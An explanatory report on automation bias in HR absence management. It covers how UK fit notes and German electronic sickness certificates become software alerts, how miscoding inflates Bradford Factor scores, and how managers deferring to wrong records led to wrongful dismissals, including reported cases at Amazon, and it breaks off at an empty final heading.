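# Automation bias in HR decisions: when managers defer to automated absence and fitness-to-work systems

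## Fit notes, absence software and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it, even when contrary evidence is available. Researchers first studied it among airline pilots and later among doctors. It also arises in human resources (HR) work, where managers rely on software to track who is off sick, for how long and with what medical evidence.

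Employers use absence systems to record absences and medical evidence, apply their attendance rules and alert managers. They use fitness-to-work systems to estimate or report whether, when or with what limits a person can work. A manager usually decides whether to act against an employee based on the output, and the employer relies on that manager to catch mistakes. If the manager does not check the output, one misfiled medical note can lead to a warning or dismissal.

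Sickness absence is common enough for small error rates to matter. In a 2025 survey of over 1,100 employers by the CIPD, the professional body for HR staff, UK employees had averaged 9.4 days off sick over the previous year, up from 5.8 days before the pandemic.

### What a fit note records

In the UK the medical evidence is normally a fit note, formally the Statement of Fitness for Work or form Med 3, which replaced the "sick note" in 2010. On the old form, doctors could advise a patient to refrain from work or state that the patient need not, according to the University of Cambridge's *Statement of Fitness for Work (‘Fit Note’)*, a procedure for the university's own managers. On the fit note the clinician ticks either "not fit for work" or "may be fit for work", and there is no box for "fit for work". Clinicians don't issue a note to someone they consider fit, and nobody needs one to return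 to work.

The UK government's *Annex B*, which explains each field of the fit note, defines "not fit" as not fit for work of any kind. On a "may be fit" note, the clinician can tick boxes to advise a phased return, altered hours, amended duties or workplace adaptations, and can add comments. *Might be fit for work*, published by Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes, gives the example of a factory employee with a back injury who could do light tasks but no heavy lifting. If the employer cannot make the changes, the employee counts as not fit, and the same note serves as the evidence. The effect of a "may be fit" note therefore depends on the employer's answer, which comes after the clinician has completed the form and is not recorded on it.

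The dates also need care, because the form has separate fields for the day of the assessment, the period covered and the day of issue, and the period can start before the issue date. Suppose an employee's first note runs out on 16 March and the clinician issues a second on 20 March, covering the absence from 17 March. Anyone who takes the issue date as the start of cover will wrongly count three days as unexplained.

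Employees can certify their own sickness for the first seven calendar days. After that they need a fit note. Acas' *Getting a fit note or self-certifying* tells them to hand it over on the seventh day or as soon as possible afterwards, and to explain any delay. Some employers ask for a note sooner, and Cambridge may require one for every absence, however short, if the pattern of absence causes concern. However, Acas warns that a clinician might refuse to write one before the seventh day.

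Since 2022, nurses, occupational therapists, pharmacists and physiotherapists, as well as doctors, have been able to issue fit notes, and digital notes no longer need an ink signature. The UK government's guidance for employers, *Getting the most out of the fit note*, describes a barcode on computer-generated notes that employers can scan into their sickness records. Employers also receive plenty of evidence in other forms, such as handwritten notes, pre-printed hospital forms, Med 10 forms for inpatient stays, and private certificates, which they may choose to accept.

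In the first six months of a condition, a fit note can last at most three months, so a long illness produces a series of notes, each of which has to be sent and filed. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Fit Note Reform* (2026) summarises responses to a government call for evidence, in which employers pointed out that patients' difficulty in getting GP appointments leaves gaps between notes. In an attendance record, an employee waiting for an appointment can look much like one who has stopped sending notes.

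### What a fit note does not decide

UK government guidance states that a fit note is advice about work in general, not the person's current job, and that employers do not have to agree with a "may be fit" assessment. An employer can commission an occupational health report for medical advice on the person's ability to do their particular job. The UK government's *Statement of fitness for work*, a guide for occupational health professionals, states that if the report and the fit note conflict, the employer has to weigh them and agree with the employee whether and how to return. An employee can return before the note expires without seeing a clinician again.

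The note is evidence for statutory sick pay, the legal minimum employers must pay, but it does not settle whether the employee is entitled to it. An employer who stops paying must explain why, and the employee can ask the tax authority, HMRC, for a formal decision. The clinician has no say in whether the absence counts towards a trigger, the level of absence at which an attendance policy calls for a meeting, warning or dismissal review. A valid note does not by itself protect an employee from dismissal, which the government guidance calls "a last resort".

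In practice most notes carry little advice. Ministers told Parliament in May 2026 that clinicians had issued over 11 million in the previous year and marked around 93% of them "not fit for work", as Hansard's *Fit Note Reform Pilot Schemes* (2026) records. In the call for evidence, 59% of 86 employers rated the process ineffective at supporting patients' work and health needs, and many found "may be fit" notes short on detail, while 82% of patients thought the process effective. Both groups chose to respond, so neither percentage describes employers or patients at large. The employers' complaint still matters, because a manager who checks software against the original note can confirm the dates and the box ticked but may learn little about what the employee can do.

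### Changes in 2026

Since 6 April 2026, employers have had to pay statutory sick pay from the first day of sickness instead of after three unpaid waiting days. In *Statutory sick pay changes 2026*, the employment solicitor Raghwani advises employers to update their payroll systems and keep clear absence records from day one. An error in the record of a two-day illness can now affect statutory pay as well as the attendance count.

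The government scheduled four pilots of changes to the fit note system in England from July 2026, lasting up to a year and covering up to 100,000 appointments. In Birmingham and Solihull, and in Coventry and Warwickshire, GPs still issue the first note where one is needed. In Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly, and in Lancashire and South Cumbria, GPs refer patients straight to a support service, which draws up a plan for staying in or returning to work. Employees can use these plans to claim statutory sick pay, according to the UK government's *Broken fit note system to be overhauled*. An employer with staff in both Birmingham and Truro may therefore receive two different documents for the same illness, and an absence system set up for Med 3 fit notes has to handle both.

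Mondaq's *Fit Note Reform* notes that the pilots do not change employers' legal duties, including the duty to make reasonable adjustments for disabled staff. Ministers intend to legislate once they have the findings. In a separate programme that works directly with employers, the Liverpool City Region was testing draft return-to-work plans by September 2026, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *New plan for Britain’s first Workplace Health System* (2026).

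### Who decides on a dismissal, and on what ground

UK law lets employers choose who makes the decision, and practice varies. Line managers usually handle the early stages. NICE, which writes guidance for the health service in England, expects them to make sure fit note information is recorded and used appropriately. At Cambridge, line managers also hold return-to-work discussions and may set attendance targets, in consultation with HR and taking account of any disability or occupational health advice.

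In larger organisations, a more senior manager with authority to dismiss typically chairs the final meeting. An HR adviser prepares the papers and advises on policy and on consistency with other cases, but usually doesn't make the decision. An appeal goes to another manager, who under the Acas code of practice on discipline should, wherever possible, not have been involved in the case before. In a small firm, the owner may do all of this alone. Extra people help only if one of them checks the medical evidence, because a dismissing manager and an appeal manager who both work from the same printout can repeat the same mistake.

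The Employment Rights Act 1996 lists the reasons that can justify a dismissal, and ill health falls under capability. In such a case, the employer accepts that the employee is ill, and the dispute is about how long the employer can reasonably be expected to wait and whether different duties or hours would help. The employer needs up-to-date medical evidence and a proper conversation with the employee.

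Dismissal for unauthorised absence falls under conduct. The employer alleges that the person stayed away without permission or good reason, or broke the rules on reporting sickness and supplying evidence. The process is disciplinary, and it can end in dismissal without notice if the employer treats the absence as gross misconduct. Repeated short illnesses don't fit neatly under either conduct or capability. Each absence may be genuine, but when the total reaches a trigger, the employer issues warnings before it considers dismissal.

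A faulty record can move a case from one ground to the other. If someone saves an employee's valid three-week note to a colleague's file, the manager will see on screen that the employee did not turn up, but not that they are ill. The manager is then likely to ask first why the employee broke the rules, when they should be asking how soon the employee expects to recover.

### Automation bias and its two errors

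A commission error means acting on a system's output when that output is wrong. In the March example, suppose the absence system lists 17 to 19 March as unauthorised because it treated the issue date as the start of cover. The second note is attached to the same record and shows the correct period, but the manager issues a warning without opening the note. The warning rests on a wrong flag, meaning an alert about an employee that is based on a mistaken record or inference. If the manager had read the note and cancelled the warning, that would have been an override, meaning a human decision that departs from what the system recommended or implied.

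An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose a clinician ticks "may be fit" and advises shorter shifts. The software files the note correctly but creates no task for the manager, who has come to assume that an empty alert list means nothing needs doing. The employee returns to full shifts and is soon off sick again. Omission errors are harder to find afterwards because there is no mistaken alert to trace.

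In both examples the manager could have seen the evidence, which the definition of automation bias requires. A manager who cannot see or request the original note may approve a wrong warning without showing automation bias. The fault then lies in how the employer has set up the review.

Automation bias is a fault in how people use a system's output, whereas a biased algorithm produces outputs that are systematically worse for some group. For example, an attendance rule that counts disability-related absence like any other will send more disabled staff to warning meetings, even if every record is accurate and every manager checks it. Automation bias can turn a random filing error into a warning for any employee. Correcting the rule will not make managers open the fit notes, but the two problems can compound each other, because a manager who accepts every alert also passes on any unfairness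 in the rule.

It is harder to distinguish automation bias from sensible reliance. Nobody can recheck every record, and a system that is usually right deserves some trust. But a system can be right about most employees without being right about most of those it flags. Suppose 1,000 people are each off for more than a week and 980 of them send valid fit notes. Software that files 98% of those notes correctly will misfile about 20 and wrongly flag the people who sent them, along with the 20 people who sent nothing. The record is then accurate for about 98% of these employees, but about half of the roughly 40 alerts are wrong.

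A manager could reasonably use that record to estimate next month's staffing, but not as the only basis for disciplining one of the 40. The 98% figure provides almost no information about that group, the consequences are serious, and the manager can open a document or telephone the employee in minutes. Whether reliance is reasonable depends on the decision as well as on the software's general accuracy.

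### How common automated absence management is

The most specific survey figure dates back to 2020, when the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions, asked workers about technologies "making or informing decisions about them at work". Of those who responded, 22% had experience of this in absence management, compared with 15% for performance ratings and 14% for work allocation. The TUC's *Technology managing people* says that the survey was not representative and drew especially on people associated with unions. The 22% is therefore not an estimate for the British workforce or a share of employers. It could be too low as well as too high, since 89% of those asked whether such tools might be in use at their workplace without their knowledge answered "yes" or "not sure".

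The payroll and HR software company SD Worx (2026) reported in June that 44% of UK employers already use AI-powered agents within HR. This newer survey comes from a vendor with products to sell, and it covers all kinds of HR work, so it does not show what share of employers use AI to manage sickness absence.

*Make Work Pay* (2026), a UK government consultation on workplace monitoring that opened in July, covers tools that track attendance and systems that use such data to make or inform decisions. It cites estimates of monitoring that range from 20% to 85%, probably because surveys define the technology differently and workers differ in how much they know about it. The government concludes that the precise extent is unclear. Earlier research by the data protection regulator found that 40% of workers who suspected their employer monitored them believed the monitoring involved timekeeping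 and access.

The consultation also notes that many monitoring systems use simple data collection or fixed rules, with no AI. Surveys that ask only about AI will miss those systems. Whether a system uses AI may make little difference to how readily managers defer to it. A program that only counts days and sends an email at the fourth absence can still wrongly flag an employee, and a manager can still act on the flag without opening the fit note.

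## How absence and fitness-to-work systems turn medical evidence into alerts

A fit note becomes an alert in five steps. The employer receives the note, a person or program extracts its dates and advice, someone codes the absence, the software applies the attendance rules, and an alert or draft letter appears on the manager's screen. Managers often see only the alert, and one based on an earlier mistake looks the same as a correct one.

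### Receiving the note

Employees may email a photo of their fit note, upload it through an app or hand over the paper for someone to scan. Until someone links the note to the absence, the system has no medical evidence for it. Suppose the software checks for a fit note on the eighth day of sickness, the first day for which a UK employee normally needs one. The employee emails the note on day seven, but the manager doesn't upload it until day ten. On day eight, the software issues a "no certificate" alert, although the employee sent the note on time.

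An unticked box can be enough to trigger an alert. Germany's federal employment agency keeps sickness records for jobseekers, and its staff tick a box when a paper certificate arrives. If they leave the box empty, the agency's instructions say that the software automatically creates a task to watch for the document (Bundesagentur für Arbeit, 2026). A clerk who files the certificate but forgets to tick the box will therefore get a reminder about a document the agency already has.

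Attaching a medical note to the wrong employee creates two faulty records. The employee who sent the note has an absence with no evidence, and the other has a note they never sent, which could hide a real gap in their own evidence.

### Extracting the dates and advice

Next, someone types the details into the system, or software reads them from the image. Dates are easy to get wrong. If a UK note runs to 04/05/2026, it ends on 4 May, but software set to the American format will record 5 April and leave 29 days unexplained, which can trigger a needless alert. If the recorded end date is too late, the employee appears to have cover they don't have, and the system doesn't raise an alert when it should.

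The clinician's advice can also be recorded wrongly. A system that offers only "fit" and "not fit" cannot properly record a "may be fit" note. If someone enters it as "fit", the software closes the absence and schedules the employee to return the next day. If the employer has not agreed to the changes the clinician advised, the record will wrongly show that the employee was fit for work and stayed away.

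Software that summarises medical documents can also add details that are not in the originals. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reported on a London man in his twenties who was invited to diabetic eye screening although he did not have diabetes. His GP record contained a summary generated by Annie, an AI tool made by Anima Health. He had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis at around that time. The summary omitted this and instead listed type 2 diabetes, chest pain from likely angina, and drugs with doses, and it gave the hospital an address in "Health City".

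The practice had a human review step. Dr Matthew Noble, answering for the NHS, told Nolan that the reviewer had spotted the mistake and started a corrected version, but was distracted and saved the original. Noble called this a one-off human error and said that Anima only suggests codes and a summary, which a person must review before filing. Anima Health did not respond to Nolan's questions. In release notes two years earlier, Anima Health (2023) had warned users that Annie's summaries could contain false information and told them always to check against the company's original form of report.

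The reviewer did not show automation bias, because they noticed the error. The review failed when the record was saved, and the mistake came to light only when a nurse questioned the diagnosis at a routine blood test. One case at a GP practice doesn't show how often such tools fail, and no employer was involved. But an HR clerk who approves software's suggested reading of a fit note could make the same mistake, and the employee might not see the record until a manager acts on it.

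### Coding the absence

A person or a default setting then gives the absence a code, such as sickness, disability-related sickness, pregnancy-related sickness or unauthorised absence. The code determines which rules the software applies. Some systems might code every absence as unauthorised until a note arrives, so a delay in uploading the note looks like a breach of the rules.

Acas suggests that employers can help avoid discrimination by not counting absences related to disability or pregnancy towards a trigger. This works only if the person entering the absence knows the reason and picks the right code. In the United States, the Family and Medical Leave Act gives eligible employees job-protected leave. If someone codes that leave as unexcused, it can count against the employee even though they had a legal right to take it.

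The rules can also contain mistakes. On *Take It or Leave It*, the law firm Seyfarth's podcast about workplace leave, Patricia Zuniga of the leave-software company FINEOS described how its compliance staff turn legal requirements into "triggers, conditions, and workflows". The software can then automatically check eligibility, calculate how long benefits last and track intermittent leave. Zuniga warned that a fault in an AI system's logic is repeated for everyone it covers, and that AI tends to follow the majority pattern in a field with many unusual cases.

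The first warning applies equally to fixed rules, such as one that lacks an exception for pregnancy. A faulty rule may be easier to discover than a clerk's mistake, because several people will have the same complaint. Correcting the rule once also fixes it for future cases.

### The Bradford Factor

Some employers use the coded absences to calculate a Bradford Factor, a score that gives frequent short absences much more weight than a single long one:

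B = S² × D

S is the number of separate spells of absence and D is the total number of days absent, usually over the previous 12 months. *The Bradford Factor*, an employee information sheet from the Royal Veterinary College, explains that only days in the employee's normal working pattern count. For someone who works Monday to Friday, an absence from Friday to Monday is therefore two days. If the software doesn't join the absence across the weekend, it records two spells instead of one, and the score rises from 2 to 8.

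Longer illnesses can produce much larger errors. Suppose an employee is off for 20 working days after an operation and sends three consecutive fit notes. This is one spell, so the score is 1² × 20 = 20. If the software opens a new absence for each note instead of extending the first, the score becomes 3² × 20 = 180, nine times as high for the same days off.

At the charity Safe Families UK, a score above 50 triggers an attendance review meeting and then a letter. Under the Isle of Man Government's *Preventing absence*, managers carry out a more formal review at 128 or above. The correct score of 20 is well below both thresholds, but the wrong score of 180 exceeds them. Even splitting the illness into two spells would give 80, enough for a meeting and letter at the charity.

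An error in the number of days changes the score far less. Recording the same illness as five days longer than it was would raise the score only from 20 to 25. To reach 180 in a single spell, an employee would have to miss 180 working days, or more than eight months.

A wrong split also makes later absences add more to the score. If the employee catches a cold and misses two more days, the correct score is 2² × 22 = 88. With the illness still split into three, it is 4² × 22 = 352. The mistake affects the score until the old spells drop out of the 12-month period.

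Miscoding can have a similar effect when the spells really are separate. Suppose an employee has three spells totalling 20 days, and two of them, totalling 12 days, relate to pregnancy. Under a policy that excludes pregnancy-related absence, the score is 1² × 8 = 8. If someone codes all three spells as ordinary sickness, the score is 3² × 20 = 180.

### From score to alert or letter

UK law sets no rules on how or when employers should review absence. Acas advises employers to start a review when an employee reaches a trigger, and to talk to the employee about the reasons for the absence. It advises against using triggers to start disciplinary action automatically. At the Royal Veterinary College, managers check the score before the return-to-work interview, tell the employee if they have hit a trigger and refer them to occupational health. In that interview, the employee can point out that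 the three absences were all for one operation.

When a system has counted consecutive fit notes as separate absences, a draft letter can make the error harder to see. The software puts the dates and score from the record into finished sentences, so the manager reads about "three periods of absence" with no sign that they came from consecutive notes. An alert headed "unauthorised absence" can also mislead if the system has established only that nobody has linked a certificate. "No certificate linked: check inbox" would be more accurate and give the manager a next step.

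### How many alerts are wrong

More accurate software can still produce a higher share of wrong alerts than in the earlier example of 1,000 employees, where half were wrong. Suppose a large employer receives 10,000 valid notes in a year and its software processes 99% of them correctly. Each of the other 100 produces a wrong "no certificate" flag. Another 50 employees fail to send a note, and the software flags them all. The manager receives 150 flags, and two thirds of them are wrong.

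Raising the accuracy to 99.9% would leave 10 wrong flags out of 60, or one in six. But managers should trust a missing-note flag less when more employees send their notes. If accuracy stays at 99% and only 10 people fail to send a note, 100 of the 110 flags will be wrong.

People with long illnesses are more likely to be wrongly flagged because they send more notes. If each note has an independent 1% chance of going astray, someone who sends six has about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of at least one wrong flag. Real errors may not be independent, because a misspelt surname in the HR database could affect every note that person sends.

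These figures are invented, and real ones will vary between employers. Some errors will hide missing notes instead of producing false alarms. An employer can estimate its share of wrong flags by taking a sample of flagged cases and looking for the notes.

### Germany's electronic certificates

In Germany, most of this process no longer involves the employee. Doctors send sickness certificates electronically to the patient's public health insurer, and since January 2023 employers have had to retrieve the data from the insurer. By December 2024, doctors had sent about 304 million of these certificates, known as eAU, according to *Änderungen ab 2025 beim eAU-Datenaustausch* (Lang, 2025), a presentation by a specialist at the public insurers' national association. Employers receive the dates but not the diagnosis, and because the dates arrive as data, their staff no longer have to read them off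 a form.

The employee still has to report the sickness and its likely length. The employer then sends the insurer a query with the start date, and the insurer replies by the next working day. The official procedure, GKV-Spitzenverband's *Verfahrensbeschreibung für die Erstattung der Meldung im Rahmen des Datenaustausches elektronische Arbeitsunfähigkeit* (2024), allows queries only about absences the employee has reported.

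Timing matters because employees usually need a certificate only if they are ill for more than three calendar days. They might not see a doctor until day four, so the procedure advises employers to wait until day five. An employer who asks sooner will often get reply code 4, "no proof on file". This is an interim message, as are two of the other codes that an employer could mistake for missing evidence:

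| Reply code | Meaning | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The insurer has no proof on file | The insurer keeps checking for 14 days and forwards anything that arrives |
| 7 | The certificate contains an error or the insurer cannot fully digitise it | The insurer has 28 days to resolve the problem; if it cannot, it sends nothing more |
| 8 | The insurer has only a private or foreign certificate | The insurer sends no dates, so the employer needs the employee's own copy |
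| 9 | The employee has changed insurer | The new insurer forwards the query to the old one |

An absence system that converts code 4 straight into "unexcused" wrongly flags an absence whenever the employer asks too early or the doctor's data arrives late. Medical practices should send certificates by midnight on the day they issue them, but some miss the deadline, according to *Anpassung Verfahren zur elektronischen Arbeitsunfähigkeitsbescheinigung (eAU)* (2025) from the textile employers' association Südwesttextil. If payday comes before the certificate arrives, the employer has to decide whether to pay. Some employers withhold part of the wages and have to correct the payslip later.

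Other certificates never arrive. In answers to employers' questions, the insurer Techniker Krankenkasse (2025) described an employee who had a certificate from an online doctor, but whose employer found nothing despite repeated queries. The insurer explained that doctors working outside the public insurance system cannot issue an eAU, and that insurers do not pass on private certificates. Another employer got contradictory results from two of the insurer's data exchanges. One showed no certificate, and the other showed an illness that counted towards sick pay. A private certificate was the likely explanation there too.

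Hospital stays cause errors in end dates. On admission, the hospital gives the insurer an expected discharge date. Lang says this estimate is sometimes poor because it does not affect billing. Since 2025 insurers have followed up with the actual date, but hospitals often report it late. From January 2027 insurers will cancel the old record and provide a new one whenever a discharge date changes, according to Haufe's *eAU-Verfahren wird ab 2027 weiter optimiert*.

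Doctors sometimes wrote "until further notice" where the form needed a date. Insurers could not convert this to a date, so they sent employers placeholders such as 31 December 9999, which disrupted their absence records. Insurers now try to clear up such errors first and send code 7 in the meantime. They also filter out duplicate certificates, which employers previously had to remove by hand.

Lang reports that the insurers found the electronic data much better in quality than the old paper certificates, and that people notice the remaining errors more because machines now process the data. Patients still receive their own copy, so a manager who sees code 4 can ask for it. However, Lang notes that no law expressly requires employees to hand over a copy when the electronic process fails, and employers handle this in different ways.

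A missing electronic record can also be a real warning. *German Court Ruling on Online Sick Leave Highlights Risks for Payroll* (van der Klis-Busink, 2026) describes an employer that could not verify an employee's certificate electronically. The employee had bought it online after filling in a questionnaire, with no contact with a doctor, and in 2025 an appeal court upheld the dismissal. The failed check gave the employer good reason to investigate, but the employer needed the investigation to distinguish this employee from someone with a genuine private certificate.

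Employers' groups want insurers to deliver certificates automatically. The chemical industry association agvChemie (2026) argued in August that retrieving certificates had shifted work onto employers without the promised simplification. The employers' confederation BDA (2026) considers the eAU progress overall but makes the same request. Automatic delivery would end premature queries, but doctors' practices could still upload certificates late, and private certificates would still be outside the system.

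### Systems that estimate fitness to work

An absence system mostly counts past events, and a manager can check the count against documents. A fitness-to-work system makes an estimate, and there may be no document that settles whether it is right.

Expected-duration guidelines are tables of typical recovery times for each diagnosis, often adjusted for how physically demanding the job is. Leave administrators compare these times with an employee's absence and may ask for more evidence when the absence runs longer. If the table gives six weeks for an operation and complications keep an employee off for nine, the absence is longer than usual, but the comparison does not show that the employee is fit to work. If the table gives the median, half of all patients will take longer. The comparison also depends on the right diagnosis being entered. Entering angina instead of tonsillitis would produce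 the wrong expected duration even if the table is accurate.

Occupational health triage sorts referrals by urgency, for example by using a questionnaire about symptoms and duties to decide who sees a doctor, who gets a telephone call and who needs no appointment. The main danger is an omission error, in which the software gives a serious case low priority, so nobody examines the employee and the manager gets no alert. Woosley, a vice-president at the claims administrator Sedgwick, writes in *AI First* that some employers are starting to use AI for the initial triage of leave claims and for drafting emails. Sedgwick has a commercial interest in the field.

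Predictive scores estimate how likely someone is to be absent or how long their leave will last. They rely on past records, so if the absence system wrongly recorded one illness as three, the employee may look prone to frequent sickness. Even a well-calibrated score describes a group. If ten employees each have a 70% chance of further absence, about three of them will have none, and the score cannot show which three. A manager who doubts a score cannot disprove it by checking a fit note. They would need current medical advice, such as an occupational health report, and for some employees they could only find out by waiting.

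The Disability Management Employer Coalition (DMEC), a US association for people who manage workplace leave, published the policy brief *Artificial Intelligence in Workplace Leave and Accommodation Management* in February 2026. The brief reports that employers increasingly use AI for tasks such as assessing eligibility for benefits, verifying medical information and predicting leave periods. It warns that automated systems may wrongly deny leave, and that unexplained refusals can lead to legal disputes. It gives no error rates. It cites a 2025 DMEC study that found little or no guidance or regulation on using AI in leave administration.

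DMEC accepts that constant human oversight may not be practical. It recommends that US states encourage periodic human review of AI decisions, review of any leave outcome that an employee contests, and clear procedures for contesting outcomes. Periodic review could uncover a rule that splits long illnesses into several spells, but it might come months too late for an employee who has already received a warning. An employee can contest a score only if someone tells them what it is and how the employer calculated it.

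## How a misprocessed fit note leads to dismissal

In 2021 the barristers Robin Allen and Dee Masters wrote a legal report for the TUC to accompany its survey of workers. In one of their four case studies, an error in processing a fit note leads to a dismissal.

A long-standing employee has had many stress-related absences during a difficult period in her personal life. Her employer's absence system automatically starts each stage of the absence procedure, and unauthorised absence counts as a disciplinary offence. She is on a final written warning for several unauthorised absences, but her attendance is now excellent and the warning is about to expire. Then she has one more unavoidable absence, which a GP's fit note explains. The system misprocesses the note, and she receives an invitation to a dismissal hearing. The system shows that she has broken the absence procedure, so the manager believes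 she has and dismisses her.

### Whether the case is real

The fit note case is best read as an illustration, because Allen and Masters name no employer, date or source for it. It could describe one real person, combine several people's experiences or be invented. They drew their case studies from academic research, other public sources and the TUC's survey, and used them to test how the law would apply. They are more specific about the sources of other examples. They trace the job advert shown to more men than women to a study of Facebook, and they support their example of automated interview scoring with research on the recruitment company HireVue.

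They also leave out most of what an investigator would want to know, including the dates on the note, the box the GP ticked, and whether someone lost the note, misread it or gave the absence the wrong code. They don't mention whether the manager could open the note or whether the employee brought a copy to the hearing.

The manager showed automation bias if the fit note was on file or the employee had it, because the manager accepted the system's output despite available evidence against it. If the note had disappeared and nobody mentioned it, the main fault lay in the employer's records. Even then, the manager could have asked the employee why she was away and whether she had seen a doctor.

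The final written warning made the error far more serious, because one more unauthorised absence was enough for dismissal. The warning was based on earlier absences that the employer had classed as unauthorised, at a time when the employee was often off with stress. A manager who found one misprocessed note would have good reason to check the evidence behind the warning, although nothing in the case study suggests that the system mishandled the employee's earlier notes.

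The story ends at the dismissal, before any appeal. Allen and Masters expect the employee could prove the mistake fairly easily by showing the fit note to the appeal manager or an employment tribunal, and they think the dismissal would probably be unfair. Proving the mistake at appeal depends on the manager being willing to look at the note. In the TUC's survey, some union representatives described managers who refused to listen and believed that technology could not be wrong. Representatives mostly hear about disputes, so their accounts do not show how common such managers are.

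### A constructed timeline

The timeline below is invented and does not describe the employee in the TUC's report. A GP signs an employee off for 28 days, but a clerk enters 8 days. The employee works Monday to Friday and is already on a final written warning.

| Date in 2026 | What happens | What would reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 June | The GP issues a fit note for 1 to 28 June, and the employee emails it to HR | No error yet |
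| Tuesday 2 June | A clerk attaches the note to the correct record but enters 8 days, so the recorded cover ends on 8 June | Comparing the end date on screen with the note |
| Tuesday 9 June | The system codes the day as unauthorised and alerts the manager | Opening the attached note |
| Friday 12 June | The system drafts an invitation to a disciplinary hearing, and the manager sends it | Opening the note or telephoning the employee |
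| Friday 19 June | The employee is too ill to attend. The manager reads a printout showing eight unauthorised working days and dismisses them | Opening the note, or postponing the hearing to hear from the employee |
| Friday 26 June | The appeal manager reads the printout and the dismissal letter, and upholds the decision | Asking for the original note |

The fit note is still valid on the day the employee loses the appeal.

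By the time of an appeal, the file contains an alert, an invitation, a printout and a dismissal letter, which are consistent because they all depend on the number the clerk typed. An appeal manager could easily mistake them for four independent pieces of evidence. Reading them more carefully would not reveal the error, so the appeal manager needs evidence that does not come from the attendance record, such as the fit note itself or the employee's account.

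The error is easiest to catch on 2 June, when the clerk can see both the note and the typed number. After that, someone has to decide to open the attached note to find the error. If the clerk had forgotten to attach the note, the manager could still discover the mistake by telephone.

An employee who has sent a valid note has no reason to expect a problem, and someone who is ill may not be reading work email. But the manager might take the employee's silence to mean there is no good explanation.

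In this timeline, managers had the evidence and deferred to the record. In real cases, managers may instead have known about a mistake but lacked the power to stop the process, or nobody may have asked them. Persuading managers to check more carefully only helps if they have a decision to make and the power to change the outcome.

### Tribunal findings without any software

UK tribunals have found similar failures in cases whose published accounts mention no absence system. Monsas, a payments company, dismissed an analyst, Mr Ajanaku, after he missed work because of an allergic reaction to peanuts. According to Personnel Today, the company accused him of failing to attend work and to say where he was, although he had explained his absence on the first day. It also accused him of gross misconduct for not producing a medical certificate. The tribunal held that this could not be misconduct and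 that the dismissal was discriminatory.

Monsas already had the explanation that it accused Ajanaku of not giving. The account does not show whether the person who dismissed him ignored his message or never saw it.

An appeal can fail in the same way. *Employer's failure to obtain updated occupational health report renders dismissal unfair*, by the law firm Gordons, describes an appeal officer who relied on a 2023 occupational health report recommending that the employee, Ms Kayongo, return to work. Later fit notes stated that she was unfit because of anxiety. The tribunal concluded that the officer should have postponed the decision and obtained current occupational health evidence on her prognosis and possible redeployment.

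In Kayongo's case, the appeal officer relied too heavily on an old medical report, much as a manager might rely too heavily on an automated alert. Employers therefore cannot assume that returning to paper files would solve the problem. But software adds to the risk because it can start disciplinary action before anyone has looked at the case.

### Amazon's attendance records

The most detailed reporting on dismissals caused by attendance software concerns Amazon. In October 2021, The New York Times' *Inside Amazon's Worst Human Resources Problem* reported that the company had fired workers across the United States after its software mistakenly marked them as no-shows. Its sources for the firings were current and former HR staff, some of whom spoke anonymously. The newspaper also obtained hundreds of pages of internal documents in which administrators described the leave system as "prone to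 delay and error".

Amazon managed leave with programs from Salesforce, Oracle, Kronos and other suppliers, and these programs did not connect properly. Staff had to enter many approved leaves by hand, which took 67 full-time employees in autumn 2020. Doctors' notes also went missing in the company's databases.

An earlier Times investigation, which the US HR association SHRM republished in July 2021, shows how this led to wrong flags. Case managers in Costa Rica handled leave requests. A new case-management system was supposed to sort incoming faxes and emails automatically, but many ended up in one huge inbox that staff had to sort by hand. After a case manager approved the leave, an office in Pune, India, had to type it into the attendance system. If the Pune office was late, the attendance system showed an unexplained absence, and the worker received a notice threatening dismissal for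 job abandonment even though Amazon had approved the leave.

The pandemic made the delays worse. The Costa Rica office had a backlog of almost 18,000 cases in early March 2020. In late April, Amazon announced that unlimited unpaid time off would end and gave workers a week to apply for leave if they wanted to stay at home without penalty. The office received another 13,500 requests that week.

Dan Cavagnaro, who worked at Amazon's Staten Island warehouse, was on leave that spring. He had suggested a June return date on a doctor's note, but he could not reach anyone about coming back. The attendance system recorded him as a no-show, and he began receiving job-abandonment notices. He sent a final email saying he wanted to remain employed, but nobody replied, and he lost his job in July. After the reporters asked about him, Amazon offered him his job back, and a spokeswoman said his case "should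 have been handled better".

The report does not mention any manager who compared Cavagnaro's note with his attendance record and believed the record. As far as the published facts show, nobody with the authority to keep him on considered his case. That is a different failure from automation bias, and training managers to question alerts would not have prevented it.

Amazon could correct mistakes when someone with authority looked into them. Alberto Castillo, a colleague of Cavagnaro's, suffered severe brain damage after catching the coronavirus, and his disability payments stopped. His wife had sent medical forms, but they never reached his case manager. The warehouse's HR manager apologised and restored ten weeks of missed payments.

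Errors could also work in an employee's favour. Amazon fired Thalia Morales, another worker at the warehouse, after an argument with a cleaner. Nobody processed the termination properly, so the company's app soon alerted her that she was missing work. She went back, completed her shift and was still employed there when the investigation appeared.

### HR staff who could not correct the record

Some Amazon staff knew about the mistakes but could do little to stop them. In *How HR mishaps left Amazon workers underpaid and out of jobs* (Brancaccio, Conlon and Garretson, 2021), the Times reporter Jodi Kantor said HR staff at different warehouses had told her they could try to reinstate workers who came back to complain, but many who had wrongly lost their jobs disappeared. Many HR workers wanted to do the right thing but felt that their circumstances made it impossible.

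These HR workers failed to correct the software's records before someone lost a job because they lacked the time, tools or authority, not because they trusted the software too much. Relying on workers to complain also hides the scale of the problem, because an employer that counts only reinstatements will miss everyone who gave up.

Amazon acknowledged some wrongful dismissals but did not disclose how many. It said workers made over a million leave requests in the pandemic's first year, double the number it had expected, and that it hired 500 people to help process them. It also said it had worked hard to contact employees before firing them. In a statement to Brancaccio's programme, Marketplace, it denied that the problems were widespread or ongoing, and said new controls had reduced the share of people who had an issue during paid leave to less than 1%.

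That figure covers all problems, including wrong payments, so the share who lost their jobs would be smaller. But the figure leaves out unpaid leave, and even a small percentage can affect many people at a company with over 1.3 million employees. Amazon planned to complete a permanent link between its leave and attendance programs in March 2022.

### Lawsuits over approved leave

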